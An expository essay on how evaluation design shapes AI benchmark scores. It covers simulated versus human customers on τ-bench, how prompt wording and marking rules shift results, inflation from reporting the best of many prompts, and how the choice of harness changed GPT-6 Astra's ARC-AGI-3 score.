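After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed their task. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. Of the conversations that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

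Some of this disagreement comes from the shop's and airline's policies. When a policy rules out what the customer wants, the correct response is to refuse, so an agent that refuses passes even though the customer leaves without the refund or the new flight. Of the conversations that participants described as blocked by a policy, 81% passed.

Customers also can't see the database, so someone playing Mei Davis would probably be satisfied with a message confirming her return, even if the agent had sent the refund to the wrong card. I therefore wouldn't treat the participants' verdicts as a more accurate version of the automatic check. The check measures whether the agent made the right changes, the survey measures whether the customer was content, and the two are only weakly related. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, which may have caused some of the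 failures.

The 63.6% is therefore the share of conversations with people in which the agent passed the check, not a satisfaction rate. Simulated customers' ratings can't replace people's ratings of the agent. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same survey, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, but much more generous about the experience. It overrated how human the agent seemed by about 55% of the scale's range.

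### A second comparison, with a smaller gap

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and first varied only the model playing the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two evaluators who chose different customer models could therefore report success rates almost 9 points apart for the same agent on the same tasks.

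The researchers could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks during its training. A simulated customer that already knew the right outcome might reveal it, much as the people questioning Hans did.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. To choose these tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six groups.

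With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. With simulated users, it succeeded on 50.0% of the 18 selected tasks, so the average gap was about 5 points. The simulated rate was 50.0% because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. The 67.0% to 75.9% figures above are not comparable because they cover all the shop tasks.

The gap was much larger at some difficulty levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Simulation thus appeared to understate the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. The understatement on the hardest tasks suggests that simulated customers are not simply easier to help than real ones.

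The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people.

The simulated customer's success rates differed on average by 11.7 points from those of Standard American English speakers and by 20.3 points from those of African American Vernacular English speakers. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

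### Why the two studies differ

The 63.6% in one study and the 45.2% in the other measure different things, so they do not conflict. Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent and all 165 tasks, whereas Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o and deliberately included as many tasks that always failed as tasks that always succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each person had played the role properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. People who forget half the request or invent an order number often cause the agent to fail, so this filter probably raised the success rate with people. Seshadri and colleagues describe no such filter. They examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation.

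Whether an evaluator should keep those conversations depends on the claim they want to make. Real customers do misread, forget and change their minds, so removing these mistakes would distort an estimate of typical performance. But participants in both studies were following written instructions, so they were more likely to forget which lamp they wanted than a customer who had actually bought the wrong one.

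Seshadri and colleagues may have found smaller differences between how people and the simulated customer wrote because their instructions left out names and personality traits and told everyone to begin by giving an email address. Even a terse customer therefore gave the agent some information it needed. People in the United States averaged about 12.5 words per message, close to the simulated customer's 13.4, but polite words appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages and 19.9% of people's.

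The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks may also explain part of the pattern they found, though they don't make this argument themselves. A task with a true success rate of 20% in simulation has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of failing five times in a row and being grouped with the tasks that "never" succeed. When people attempt it later and the agent sometimes succeeds, the simulation will appear to underestimate the agent's success rate, even if people and simulated customers are equally easy to help. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for results selected because they are extreme to be less extreme the next time.

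A simple assumption gives an idea of its size. If every true success rate from 0% to 100% is equally common among the tasks, a task that succeeds in k out of five runs has an expected true rate of

(k + 1) / 7

For a task with no successes, this gives 14%, so chance could explain about 14 of the 31 points by which people exceeded the simulation on the hardest tasks. For a task with three successes, it gives 57%, which explains only 3 of the 21 points by which people fell short of the simulation on the moderate tasks.

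The assumption is probably too generous in that second case. Across all the shop tasks, the simulated success rate with GPT-4o as the customer was 67.8%, so tasks at the 60% level should rise slightly on a second attempt. Regression to the mean therefore plausibly explains much of the apparent pessimism on hard tasks, but it is a poor explanation for the optimism on moderate tasks. The evidence for that optimism comes from only three tasks, though, which may have been unusual.

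Another result in the same study suggests that the levels were unstable. Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with a simulated customer told to limit its politeness, and 11 of them changed level. The researchers take this as evidence that the prompt matters, and it may well be, but a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level in about three out of four repeats by chance alone. Repeating the five runs with the original prompt would have shown how much of the change was noise. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times to get a reliable success rate for each. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 22 points with five runs and 8 points with 40.

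### Making simulated customers less helpful

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulated customer to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
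| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulated customer became less polite and held back a little more information, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between the agent's success rates in simulation and with people grew from 18 to 29 points. An evaluator who had checked only politeness and early disclosure would have judged the new prompt an improvement.

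Seshadri and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they gave the simulated customer a name and home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The average gap between simulated customers and real people shrank by 7.9 points for India, grew by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, used extra software as well as a prompt to simulate customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, lose patience, or send very short and unfinished messages. The software tracks the facts the agent needs and makes sure the customer eventually supplies them all, so missing information can't explain why an agent does worse with one of these customers.

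Five models served as agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Customers who wandered off the subject lowered success rates the most, by 29.1% on average relative to cooperative customers. On τ-bench, for example, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 41.4% to 32.3%. Impatience and unfinished messages had almost no effect on GPT-4.1-mini on τ-bench.

Combining two behaviours had a larger effect. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell from 92.7% to 76.1% with customers who both went off topic and left messages unfinished. The rate was 87.6% when Shim and colleagues only described the same two behaviours in the customer's prompt.

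Difficult simulated customers help expose an agent's weaknesses, but they don't necessarily make a test more neutral. Customers in the wandering condition complain if the agent ignores their small talk, and each reply uses up some of the agent's 30 steps. An evaluator who wants to estimate typical performance needs to know how many real customers behave this way. If few do, a test full of chatty customers will underestimate the agent's performance, just as a test full of obliging ones will overestimate it.

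*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tackles this problem by automatically rewriting a program that produces instructions for simulated customers, and keeping the versions whose conversations most resemble those that Zhou and colleagues collected from people. The search also rewards variety, so that the customers don't all become irritable in the same way. The resulting instructions are quite specific. For example, one tells a customer to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time.

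In a blind comparison of 87 conversations, people judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated customers. Prompting can therefore make a simulated customer much more convincing, at least when human conversations guide the choice of prompt. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result is still a reason for caution, because a simulated customer can sound human without producing the same success rates as people.

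The study also trained agents on these conversations and tested them with 36 people in 239 live chats. The new agent completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with standard simulated customers. The 23% improvement reported in the paper is relative; the absolute gap is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were split evenly between the two agents, the standard error of that gap would be about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

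Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, had 283 people compare assistants trained with different simulated users. One simulated user was a model prompted to play a person. The assistant trained with it scored higher in conversations with that simulated user as training went on, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The other simulated user was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with it 58% of the time.

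This seems at odds with Zhou and colleagues' finding that specially trained simulated customers were among the least realistic. The tasks probably explain the difference. Suh and colleagues studied open-ended chat, where a simulated user needs only a general aim. A τ-bench customer has to stick to a name, an order and a list of preferences, and a model trained to write like a person may be bad at following detailed instructions.

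### Using people to check a smaller set

Simulated customers are still useful. When Yao and colleagues paired a GPT-4o agent with a GPT-4 customer, running both models cost about 61 cents per shop task, and an evaluator can repeat the task at any hour. The people in Seshadri and colleagues' study were expected to take 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. Simulated customers also make agents easier to compare, because the evaluator can give every agent the same customer model with the same instructions.

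Shim and colleagues' results give some support to this use. Their five agents ranked in the same order on τ-bench with every type of customer, cooperative or not, and the same was true on MultiWOZ. But the gaps between agents changed. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini led Qwen3-235B by about 15 points with cooperative customers and 32 points with customers who wandered off the subject. Two agents with closer scores could plausibly swap places.

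Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the agents still rank in the same order and whether the main conclusions hold. Agreement between several simulated customers helps rule out the possibility that a result depends on one model, but all of them may reveal too much information.

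Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their main language. Seshadri and colleagues found an 11-point difference between two groups of Americans, so a simulated customer checked against only one group could pass and still be badly wrong about another.

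## Choosing the wording and marking the answers

Even a test without a conversation needs someone to write the question, and the wording can change the score. One objection to evaluator neutrality is therefore that no test can be neutral, because every test needs some wording and any wording has some influence.

No prompt is perfectly neutral, but a neutral evaluation only requires realistic inputs, and people ask the same question in many ways. No single voter is neutral either, so pollsters choose voters without knowing their answers. An evaluator can likewise choose wordings without knowing which ones raise the score, and can mark correct answers as correct whichever wording produced them.

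### One question in three formats

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. The table shows three of them, slightly shortened and filled in with an invented question about which planet is closest to the Sun.

| Options | End of the prompt | A correct reply | Begins with "B"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) Venus, B) Mercury, C) Earth, D) Mars | "Response:" | B | Yes |
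| Option A: Venus, Option B: Mercury, and so on | A request to reply "I have chosen option [choice]" | I have chosen option B | No |
| 1. Venus, 2. Mercury, 3. Earth, 4. Mars | "Response:" | 2 | No |

A marking rule that accepts only replies beginning with "B" gives this model one mark for three correct answers. It fails even the second reply, which follows the instructions exactly. A looser rule can pass wrong answers. If the evaluator accepts any reply containing a capital B, "It can't be B, so A" will pass.

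Many tests don't let the model write a reply. The software calculates how likely the model is to continue with each option letter and takes the most likely letter as the answer. Hua and colleagues used this kind of method for their strict marking of multiple-choice questions. If the model would have written "I have chosen option B", all four letters are unlikely as the first word, and the most likely of them may not be B.

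Strict rules can also cost correct answers to open questions some of their marks. For questions about stories, the rule measured how many words the reply shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years".

### Two results from 2023

The models in this part of the story are long out of date, but the results help explain why evaluators worry about wording.

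In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap they report was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was about a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format.

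Most of those scores came from comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead required the reply to begin with the exact answer, the gaps were even larger.

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The text of Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), compares Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with an earlier record of 86.4%. GPT-4 had set that record with a simpler method, a prompt containing five worked examples. Gemini Ultra instead wrote out its reasoning 32 times per question. If enough attempts agreed, the software used their shared answer. Otherwise, it used the model's single most likely answer without written reasoning.

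The report's table of results also gives both methods for both models:

| | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts with written reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra scores about 2.7 points higher than GPT-4 with the first method and 2.7 points lower with the second. The first method, which uses 32 attempts, raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9. Google also described Gemini Ultra as the first model to exceed the human expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, but that claim holds only with the 32 attempts.

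Each row is a fair comparison in that both models had the same help, and Google labelled the methods. But the winner depends on the row, so an evaluator can favour a model by choosing which row to report. Realistic use doesn't determine which row to choose, since few people generate 32 answers to a question or put five solved exam problems before it.

### Marking by meaning

Hua and colleagues asked how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how the answers are marked. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, questions from six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. Where they could, they marked the answers both with a strict rule and with a language model as judge. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

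On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. The range of 0.17, or 17 points, that Hua and colleagues report for the judged scores can't be right, because twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least about 3.5 points. The true range is probably 1.7 points.

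They measured how much the ranking of the models changed between templates by averaging Spearman's rank correlation over every pair of templates. A value of 1 means that the models always rank in the same order, and 0 means that the order under one template does not help predict the order under another. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

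| Benchmark | Models | Strict rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper had no strict rule for the sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, where the judge's correlation was 0.81. On NarrativeQA, it reports the rule's correlation as 0.40 in the text and 0.59 in the table, but the judge's correlation was higher than either figure.

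Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for the judge on the three science benchmarks, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but these correlations include three commercial models that the strict rule could not score. On ARC-Challenge, all three scored at least 93%, while the four open models scored between 82% and 91%, so including the commercial models makes the ranking easier to preserve. Among the four open models alone, the ranking on GPQA Diamond still changes a lot from template to template.

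For these models and templates, then, the marking caused most of the variation in average scores. The same thing happened with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so better models don't explain the result. Switching from the rule to the judge cut its standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised its average from 37% to 56%. A rule can also produce stable rankings. The rule for MATH recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. However, Hua and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks from Sclar and colleagues' study, so it is still unknown how much of the 76-point gap came from the marking.

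Steady averages can also hide changes in individual answers. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was right under every template or wrong under every template for only 52% of the questions. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%, which Hua and colleagues consider high agreement. But a steady average doesn't help someone who asks a question in only one wording, and for nearly half of the GPQA questions, the wording affected whether Gemma-2 got the answer right.

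### What a lenient judge can hide

The judge is instructed to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. If a prompt requests the sentence "I have chosen option B" and the model replies "B", the judge marks the answer correct. Most readers would too, but a program that searches for the full sentence would not find it. Using the judge can therefore hide a real failure to follow instructions.

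The students' marking doesn't show how often this happened, because they too judged only whether each answer was correct. It does suggest that the judge wasn't too generous about content. The students had to mark ambiguous answers wrong, yet their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving each reply two marks, one for correctness and one for format. Suppose that 90 of 100 replies are correct and 70 of those also follow the requested format. A strict score of 70% understates how many questions the model answered correctly, while a lenient score of 90% doesn't show that a program couldn't use 20 of the correct replies. In Lovett's terms, following the format is an access skill in a science exam, but it becomes a target skill if the evaluator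 wants to know whether other software can use the model's answers.

The judge model also has a prompt, so evaluators must choose wording for the marking too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models with two sets of instructions that differed in style but not in meaning. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that agreement between judge prompts with almost the same meaning ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.7.

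Hua and colleagues' judge checks replies against a known answer, which is usually easier than choosing the better of two responses, so it is probably more consistent than judges that make that choice. They tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge and got nearly identical results. They don't report a test with reworded judging instructions.

### Wordings that change the answer itself

Two studies from 2026 show where better marking helps and where it doesn't. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models on questions in five wordings. For each pair of models, they measured how much the accuracy gap changed between wordings. If one model leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the gap changes by 17 points.

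They first marked the option letter that the model was most likely to begin its reply with, as many tests do. They then added a line reading "ANSWER:" to the prompt and marked the letter there instead. This cut the median spread from 25 points to 5 on questions about graphs, which are networks of points and links, but changed almost nothing on questions about molecules and written music. These results support Hua and colleagues' explanation for one of the three kinds of question.

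Wording mattered more when the models could use tools. For one question, Qwen3-8B had to give the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, and it had a tool that counts them. Under four wordings, it used the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong, an error that more lenient marking could not fix.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's result directly into the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings. An evaluator who did this in an ordinary test would be compensating. Across the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points when models decided for themselves whether to use a tool and 2 points when they received the result. In 4 of the 15 pairs of models, each model led the other by more than 5 points under some wording when they had tools, but this happened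 in no pair without tools.

Part of the cause was that one wording asked for the answer alone, which led some models to use their tools much less. Many evaluators would consider this instruction harmless, and it probably makes marking easier. On graph questions, the share of attempts in which Llama-3.1-8B used a tool varied by 69 percentage points between wordings, but by only 9 after the researchers removed the instructions about the form of the answer. Tool use also depended on the harness. On molecule questions, three models used their tools under every wording once the harness let them make calls in their own built-in format.

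In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on messier inputs, including typos, missing words, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. They averaged results over six multiple-choice benchmarks and reported the largest drop from each kind of change. Changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered scores by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1 point or less for most of the open models, which is consistent with Hua and colleagues' results, but GPT-5 lost 5.7 points.

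Both teams used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues warn that this may make questions easier by putting them in more standard language. Twelve such paraphrases may therefore vary less than the same question worded by twelve people.

The drops from messy inputs also call for some caution. The typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which is more than most people make. The software accepted answers only inside a particular tag, so it would mark a correct answer outside the tag as wrong. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of typos from ordinary variation between runs.

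### Reporting the best of twelve prompts

An evaluator can inflate a score even when no prompt is better than any other. Suppose that 12 prompts are equally good and that the model's average score is 70%. Chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is about what 200 separate questions would produce. If the scores follow a normal distribution and are independent, the best of n prompts has an expected score of

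average + m(n) × standard deviation

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 draws, m is about 1.63, so the best prompt scores 4.9 points above the average, or 74.9%. With two prompts the bonus is 1.7 points, and with 40 it is about 6.5.

An evaluator who reports the best score from 12 prompts for one model, but tries only one prompt on its rival, would on average give the first model a 4.9-point lead even if the two were equally good. Trying 12 prompts on both removes that bias from the comparison if their scores vary equally, but both scores are still too high. Accurate marking makes it less tempting to pick the best prompt, because there is less to gain. With the judge, Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of half a point for Gemma-2, at which the best of 12 prompts would gain only 0.8 points.

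Prompts differ in quality, so the one that scores highest in a search may be both better and luckier than the rest. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly ranked prompts on samples of 50 school arithmetic problems. The most frequent winner came first only around 40% of the time. The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. The second score still reflects any real advantage but isn't inflated by the luck that helped the prompt win. This also works when an evaluator is deliberately searching for a model's best performance.

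An evaluator with enough prompts to choose from can produce almost any ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) used about 40 prompts per task to test six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Choosing prompts to favour one model could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompts.

### Three ways to choose the wording

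Fixing the prompt before seeing any scores prevents the evaluator from picking a favourable one. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a leaderboard that uses simple, standardised prompts for every model and publishes all the raw prompts and predictions. Other people can then mark the answers again with a different rule. Naming the benchmark doesn't fix the prompt, though. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares how three implementations of MMLU rank the same models.

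A fixed prompt doesn't depend on the result the evaluator hopes for, but it may still favour one model. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), different models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. The evaluator could compensate by writing a separate prompt for each model, but would then have to put equal effort into each one.

Another option is to test many prompts and report the distribution of scores. Sclar and colleagues built software that searches for the best and worst formats within a set budget and reports the range between them. This approach is neutral only between the wordings in the pool, so a reader needs to know who wrote them and how. The range tends to grow as the evaluator adds prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski went from five wordings to ten on the molecule questions with tools, the range grew by a median factor of 2.88. An average with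 a standard deviation is easier to compare between studies. An evaluator who can't ask every question in every wording can assign each question one wording at random, which still gives a fair estimate of the average but reveals less about the spread.

The evaluator can also collect wordings from real users, such as by showing people a problem and having them ask about it in their own words. If the sample is representative, common ways of asking count for more than rare ones, and typos appear about as often as people make them. The score is neutral about how users ought to write, so it is the best match for a claim about typical performance. However, it applies only to the kind of people in the sample, and someone has to check that each person's version has the same correct answer. If a person leaves out a fact the model needs, the evaluator also has to decide whether the model should have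 asked for it.

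## The software around the model: ARC-AGI-3

In a task with many steps, the instructions are only a small part of what a model reads. Software called a harness assembles the rest before each step, including whatever the model gets to see of its own earlier work. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

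### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that builds tests of AI, introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a block has moved left, and push it against other shapes to see what happens. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

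There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 private games for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Ten members of the public try each game without having seen it before. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and takes the middle result, or the less efficient of the two middle results if the number is even. If h is that result and a is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for the level is

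(min(1.15, h / a))²

A model that matches the human figure gets 100%. If it takes 20 actions where people need 10, it gets 25%, and if it takes 100 it gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that plays four levels as efficiently as people and fails the fifth gets 67%. The overall score is the average across games.

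A score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a model solved 62.7% of the games, and a typical person would score below 100%. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but it accepts a game if at least two of the ten testers finish it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the harness does on each turn

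A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. On each turn, the harness converts the grid to text, adds the instructions and some record of the game so far, and sends everything to the model. It then finds the chosen action in the model's reply, passes it to the game and collects the new grid. The official instructions tell the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. They also tell it that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can include notes for later use.

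The record soon becomes too long to send in full. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, that limit allows about 42 grids. People take around 50 actions to complete one level of one public game.

After each move, the official harness also discarded the model's private reasoning, which many recent models write out before they reply. The model could still see its recent moves and short notes, but not the thinking that led to them. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again every turn from a list of moves and a few brief notes.

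A harness can make up for this in several ways. It can send back the earlier reasoning with each request, or replace a long history with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. A harness from Duke University lets the model write small programs that search its past moves. Another, from the company Symbolica, has a supervising model that does not play the game and reads only short summaries from the models that do. All of these methods stabilise the model, and they also compensate if the model would not have kept adequate notes by itself.

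OpenAI tested retained reasoning and compaction with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published scores only for the two changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The Decoder's headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is based on comparing this 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard. The leaderboard uses the semi-private games, on which Sol had scored 7.8%, so the two models played different games. They also used different harnesses.

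### One model with two harnesses

When OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize tested it with both kinds of harness and described the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game, it used a single short line to record the turn number, its coordinates, that it was carrying nothing and that it faced west.

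The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's provider. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. The model, the semi-private games and the scoring stayed the same.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The last column is calculated from the scores.

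| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each column, so they differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be chance. Astra also scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, which is the oddest result and hard to interpret from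 single runs.

The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level of effort, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from games that Astra never finished with the Standard harness. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations of game and effort. Astra solved the game with both harnesses in only 167 of them, or 35%. Its Provider Adapter scores on the semi-private games were never below 96.7%, so most of the failures probably happened with the Standard harness.

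ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models like for like, because models from every company get the same interface. It uses the Provider Adapter result to measure how well a model performs with the features its own company built for it. It now reports both, with labels.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two changed settings, but not that Sol and Opus 5 had run without them. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The announcement also quoted ARC Prize's president saying that Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a figure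 that also comes from the Provider Adapter.

### Harnesses built for the games

ARC Prize has been cautious about harnesses since it launched the benchmark. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from people. A less obvious version might tell the model to first find the object it controls, or give it a route-finding tool because the designer knows many of the games have mazes. In both cases, part of the score comes from the designer's understanding of the games.

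In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize therefore barred harnesses from the official leaderboard and gave every model the same instructions and no tools. It called this testing without a harness, though it still used a minimal one. Results with other harnesses go on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify by default.

ARC Prize supported this rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

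This pair of results is weak evidence for that conclusion, because neither game is among the three that ARC Prize lists as the researchers' targets. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But if ARC Prize's list is complete, the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another. Separate averages for the three known games and the 22 others would show how much of the gain extends to unseen games. The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and reply in the right format, so those weren't the obstacle.

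The competition on the private games also provides a little evidence. When ARC Prize (2026) announced the first milestone prize, it noted that one of the three winning entries had done best with all its extra machinery switched off. The entry's author had found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

### Features that customers already have

OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. It argues that evaluators should leave these settings on because they match real use. On this view, the official harness hindered the model.

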